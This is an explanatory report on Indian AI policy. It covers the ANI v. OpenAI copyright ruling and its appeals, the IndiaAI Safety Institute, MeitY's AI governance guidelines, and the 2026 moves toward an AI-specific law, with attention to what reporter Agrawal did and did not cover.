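Agrawal's part in Hindustan Times' coverage of the case is unconfirmed. The paper's report on a February 21, 2025, hearing, *HC experts differ in OpenAI copyright case*, is by Kakkar (2025). The two experts the court had appointed to advise it disagreed. One of them, the law professor Arul George Scaria, argued that OpenAI extracted facts and patterns from the articles rather than republishing their wording, and that copyright law allowed this "non-expressive" use.

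Hindustan Times has an interest in the outcome because it belongs to the Digital News Publishers Association, which joined the case on ANI's side, according to Bar and Bench's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*. Kakkar's story nevertheless opens with Scaria's argument, which favoured OpenAI, so it has no obvious slant.

On July 24, 2026, Justice Amit Bansal refused to grant ANI an interim injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI from using ANI's content until the trial ended. The ruling followed 32 hearings, according to CMS's *ani media pvt ltd v. openai opco llc* (2026). He accepted that storing the articles was a form of reproduction, but found that training fell within "private or personal use, including research", one of the purposes for which Section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act permits "fair dealing".

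According to Conventus Law, he reasoned that a company could rely on this exception because Parliament had written "non-commercial" into several others but not this one. He also reasoned that research no longer meant only research by humans, and that the use was private because the public never saw the training data. He then decided that the dealing was fair because OpenAI had used the articles only for training, ANI had shown no loss of subscribers or revenue, and the public benefited from AI.

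His reasoning about ChatGPT's answers depended more on gaps in ANI's evidence. The articles ANI relied on dated from August and September 2024, after the training-data cutoff for the models in question, so the models could not have memorised them. He also found that the answers did not closely resemble the articles. ANI could still present older articles and better examples at trial.

All of these findings are provisional, which the headline "OpenAI did not violate copyright laws" does not convey. The weakest step is probably the one on private use. OpenAI sells the public a product made from the training data, so "private or personal use" is a strange description of its business, even though nobody outside the company can read the data.

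### The copyright paper and the appeals

The ruling also departed from a proposal by another part of the government. In December 2025 a committee led by the commerce ministry's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) published a working paper on generative AI and copyright that proposed a mandatory blanket licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and copyright owners could not refuse but would receive royalties set under the law. The paper left open whether fair dealing already covered training, as Bar and Bench's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* explains.

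Justice Bansal wrote that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it needed licences from multiple sources, and that an injunction would particularly hurt models being developed in India. This is a good argument against making developers negotiate with each publisher, but a weaker one against the DPIIT proposal, which would replace those negotiations with a single licence. Royalties would still add to a startup's costs, by an amount that would depend on the rate.

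ANI appealed, and on September 15 a two-judge bench asked OpenAI to respond. Srivastava reported the agency's main arguments in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*. Indian law has a closed list of permitted purposes, unlike the open-ended "fair use" test in the United States, and ANI says the judge stretched the list to cover commercial exploitation at scale. ANI also points out that OpenAI pays publishers, including the Financial Times, for news, and asks why it needs those licences if training is free.

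That second argument points to a tension in the ruling. In October 2024 ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million, and the judge treated the offer as proof that money could compensate ANI later. But the offer is also evidence of a market for training data, which free copying would damage. ANI also argues that removing its content could hardly harm AI development, since OpenAI calls that content a minuscule fraction of its data. This is persuasive for an order limited to ANI, but less so if every other publisher could then get the same order.

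OpenAI is also contesting part of the ruling. Justice Bansal had held that Indian courts could hear the claim because storage on American servers was only the last step in a process that began with copying from India. On November 21 OpenAI asked the court to rule that Indian copyright law cannot cover training done abroad, according to *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. The judges were due to hear the appeal on December 5. If OpenAI wins on this point and ANI wins on fair dealing, foreign companies could train on Indian news without a licence, while Sarvam and others that train in India on the mission's chips would need one.

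## What did she report on India's approach to AI safety and to a general AI law?

Besides chips and models, the IndiaAI Mission funds safety research under its "Safe and Trusted AI" component. In October 2024 Hindustan Times reported that the government wanted to add an AI safety institute. Officials had presented the idea to companies, academics and civil-society groups at a closed meeting on October 7. Six people who knew about the meeting told the paper that the institute would help set standards and guidelines for AI development but would not regulate it.

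Agrawal may have written the story, since MeitY was her beat, but her byline is unconfirmed. The original has not been found, and OdishaBytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) retells it without naming a reporter, so the story can be credited only to the newspaper. It is also unconfirmed whether she covered the two big international AI meetings of late 2023, the Bletchley summit in Britain and the Global Partnership on AI's meeting in New Delhi.

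### The October 2024 meeting

The mission's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, chaired the meeting. The ministry had consulted Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, along with industry associations, several Indian Institutes of Technology and groups such as Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights.

MeitY sent them two sets of questions in advance. One covered the institute's goals, structure and partners, and how it could develop safety tools suited to "India's unique challenges". The other covered how it could form partnerships and win support. As OdishaBytes described them, neither set mentioned enforcement powers. Officials were asking for advice on almost everything else, so they had probably ruled out a regulator before the meeting.

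Two other records support the story. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a non-profit, sent its *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024) to Singh on October 4, three days before the meeting. In December, a member of the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, asked whether the institute would be an adviser or a regulator. The government confirmed that it had held a consultation and said the institute should be a "key pillar in advancing AI governance". That phrase could describe either role, so the official answer was less clear on this question than the newspaper's unnamed sources.

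The meeting also covered how the institute might work with its foreign counterparts. Britain had opened the first such institute in November 2023 with £100 million, and the United States and Japan had followed. In May 2024 a group of countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, agreeing to create or expand safety institutes and to share research. India is not on OdishaBytes' list of signatories.

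### An institute without powers

The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. *India Takes the Lead*, from the mission's own agency, IndiaAI, places it under the Safe and Trusted pillar. The institute has a "hub-and-spoke" design: a central office coordinates the work, and universities and other partners do much of the research. This uses existing expertise cheaply, but it suits long research projects better than urgent tests of a new model, which need staff, secure computers and agreements with the developer to be ready in one place.

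The research began before the institute did. By December 2024 the government had already selected projects on subjects such as algorithm auditing, bias and machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data). In a second call for proposals, it sought work on watermarking, deepfake detection, risk assessment and stress testing. By late July 2026 the government was supporting 13 projects under the pillar, according to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. That figure does not show whether the institute has tested any leading model.

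Indian commentators had debated what powers such a body should have. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, argued for an Indian institute and compared the powers of institutes elsewhere. Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute* set out the stakeholders' case for a body that would advise and build skills. One good reason for that design is that a developer will probably share more about a model's failures with a body that can't fine it. An advisory institute also doesn't need a new law, and India already has regulators with powers over particular industries.

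The Reserve Bank of India, which supervises banks, shows how this could work. In early June 2026 it gave banks and other firms it regulates until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyber risks from frontier AI (the most capable models). It then published draft guidance on managing the risks of models that banks use, including AI models bought from other companies. The safety institute could design tests, and the Reserve Bank could make banks run them.

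But nobody supervises a general-purpose chatbot the way the Reserve Bank supervises a bank. Sridhar (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, argued against relying on an institute that cannot enforce anything. An advisory institute can do little except complain if a developer refuses to hand over a model or ignores a bad result. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that by September 2026, incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had revived the Indian debate over binding oversight and independent testing.

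A law could meet much of this objection by requiring developers to give the institute access to their models while leaving penalties to other bodies. Companies would then have less reason to treat the testers as enforcers, though they would still worry about who would receive the results.

### The governance guidelines

MeitY was working on general guidelines for AI at the same time. A subcommittee formed in November 2023 had prepared a draft, but a year later the ministry had still not published it. Disagreement among officials was one likely reason, according to *India’s Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), which drew on 17 anonymous interviews with officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. MeitY favoured a light touch, but one official who helped frame AI policy said the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks. Another suggested that the March 2024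 advisory resulted from a different agency's influence. If so, that would help explain why MeitY dropped the permission requirement so quickly.

Views outside government were less divided. None of the industry representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed supported a standalone AI law. Most of the civil-society representatives also opposed a comprehensive law, at least for now, although academics thought existing laws were inadequate for some new risks. Lawyers were split between applying existing law and passing a separate statute.

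MeitY published the draft for comment in January 2025. It mostly proposed ways for the government to organise itself and contained little that would bind a company, though Rautray (2025), in *AI Governance Guidelines*, called it a glimpse of India's proposed AI regulation. AI affects banking, medicine, telecoms and many other fields, and a regulator that oversees only one of them may miss a problem common to several. The draft therefore proposed a coordination committee of ministries and regulators, with a technical secretariat to pool expertise and study risks.

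The secretariat would also keep a database of AI incidents, which the draft described as a way to learn from failures rather than to punish whoever reported them. Companies would make voluntary commitments, such as publishing transparency reports. The weakness of both ideas is that companies with a lot to hide have little reason to take part.

In July 2025, MeitY appointed a new committee to develop the framework, according to a later PIB explainer. The result was MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published on November 5. The table shows what happened to the draft's main proposals.

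| Task | Draft, January 2025 | Final guidelines, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating ministries and regulators | Coordination committee | AI Governance Group |
| Technical advice | Technical secretariat | Technology and Policy Expert Committee, plus the IndiaAI Safety Institute |
| Learning from failures | Incident database | Incident database kept |
| Company conduct | Voluntary commitments | Still mainly voluntary |
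| New legislation | Existing laws first, with gaps to study | No separate AI law for now, but targeted amendments possible |

The final version defined the safety institute's place in the system but changed the draft's approach very little. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) described it as an attempt to put the January recommendations into practice. The final version also set out seven principles, or "sutras", one of which favours innovation over restraint, all else being equal.

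Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, objected that the 66-page document relied largely on industry to regulate itself. *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, in Tech Policy Press, argued more specifically that voluntary commitments need a competitive market, in which customers can leave a careless company for a better one. India's competition authority, however, had found that a few large firms dominated several levels of the AI industry. This argument is strong because it applies even to companies that make a promise sincerely. If keeping the promise becomes expensive and customers have nowhere else to go, a company can break it without losing business. The article also acknowledged that the guidelines left room for mandatory duties later.

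Agrawal reported little on this subject. No known story under her byline covers the January draft or the final guidelines. Sejal Sharma covered the final guidelines for Hindustan Times after Agrawal had left the paper.

The government set up the coordinating group in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group, a longer name that reflects its wider job. According to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026), officials expected the group to direct most funding to a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months. It would also plan retraining for workers whose jobs AI might replace. So the group has to promote AI as well as propose limits on it, and a strict safety rule could delay the results it is supposed to deliver.

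### From guidelines to a law

In late 2024 MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said existing laws had "proved reasonably effective" against misrepresentation and deepfakes, as quoted in Security Today's *Indian Govt to launch National AI Safety Institute soon*. Nadkarni wrote that in December 2025 the government still preferred to rely on existing laws.

The first signs of a change came in April 2026, when unnamed officials told Aryan that the new group would probably push for a single legal framework for every company offering AI tools in India, including the developers of language models and chatbots. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, confirmed the general direction on June 11. According to Nadkarni's July column, he told the Press Trust of India that the country needed an AI-specific law because AI had changed the world for which Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000.

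Krishnan followed on July 3, saying, "Probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation," according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). On July 9 he said the government would start consulting interested groups and drafting legislation. He later attributed the shift partly to events abroad, telling NDTV Profit that the United States had been the "loudest voice" against regulation but was now controlling access to some frontier models. Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) carried his remarks.

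Business Standard gave the fullest account of what the law might contain. It reported that officials were looking for gaps in the IT Act and the guidelines, according to a summary in Outlook Business' *What Is Safe Harbour*. The officials were considering the liability of companies that develop advanced models, rules for synthetic media, consent for the use of data, and who owns the data that AI systems process. Ojha's (2026) *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!*, in the paper's Hindi edition, reported that the law could also create a risk framework for companies launching new AI services in India.

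Liability is the hardest of these questions. A social network can point to the person who wrote a defamatory post, but nobody wrote the defamatory claim that a chatbot invents in reply to an innocent question. Developers can argue that they only supply a tool and that users decide what to do with it. An official told Business Standard that this argument was unfair, according to AskFuzz's *India develops well calibrated AI law framework*, but that is a machine-written news summary and so a weak source for the exact words.

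The same official reportedly said that all these companies currently count as intermediaries, which would mean the law could take away safe harbour that developers already have. The government's answer to Parliament in July left open whether they all count as intermediaries. If some developers never had safe harbour, the law would be less radical and would mainly clarify their position.

Liability may also have to be divided. A bank's chatbot might give a customer false advice because the underlying model is unreliable, or because the bank connected it to outdated records. Manish Mohta, the founder of Learningspiral.ai, told Outlook Business that developers, businesses and users should share responsibility in proportion. The principle is sensible, but a court would still need a rule for dividing responsibility, and the customer would need to know whom to sue.

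Like the permission clause of March 2024, the proposed risk framework concerns what a company must do before launch. Published conditions would be better than permission from an unnamed office, because a company could read them in advance. But MeitY has already intervened before a launch without an AI law. In mid-2026 it asked WhatsApp to hold back a new username feature in India while the ministry consulted on the risk of fraud, and gave the company three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under the safe-harbour rules. Nadkarni said the episode raised questions about whether safe harbour was becoming a way to approve products.

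In October 2024, Hindustan Times reported that officials wanted a new body that would set standards without regulating. By 2026 they were discussing binding duties for the companies that build AI. That was a big change from the 2024 position, but less of a break with Agrawal's own confirmed reporting. In November 2023 she had quoted Vaishnaw as saying that the deepfake regulation could take the form of an act, although it would have covered only deepfakes rather than AI in general.

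Vaishnaw has kept part of the older approach. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that on October 8, 2026, he promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Prokerala's longer version, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), adds that he wanted a "techno-legal solution", since legislation alone could not govern AI, and that he expected industry to take the main responsibility for tackling the risks. On October 23 he said the risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

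The paper was still delayed on December 6, four weeks after his deadline. MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The government has not published a draft bill either, so the public knows the proposals on liability and risk only from officials' descriptions.
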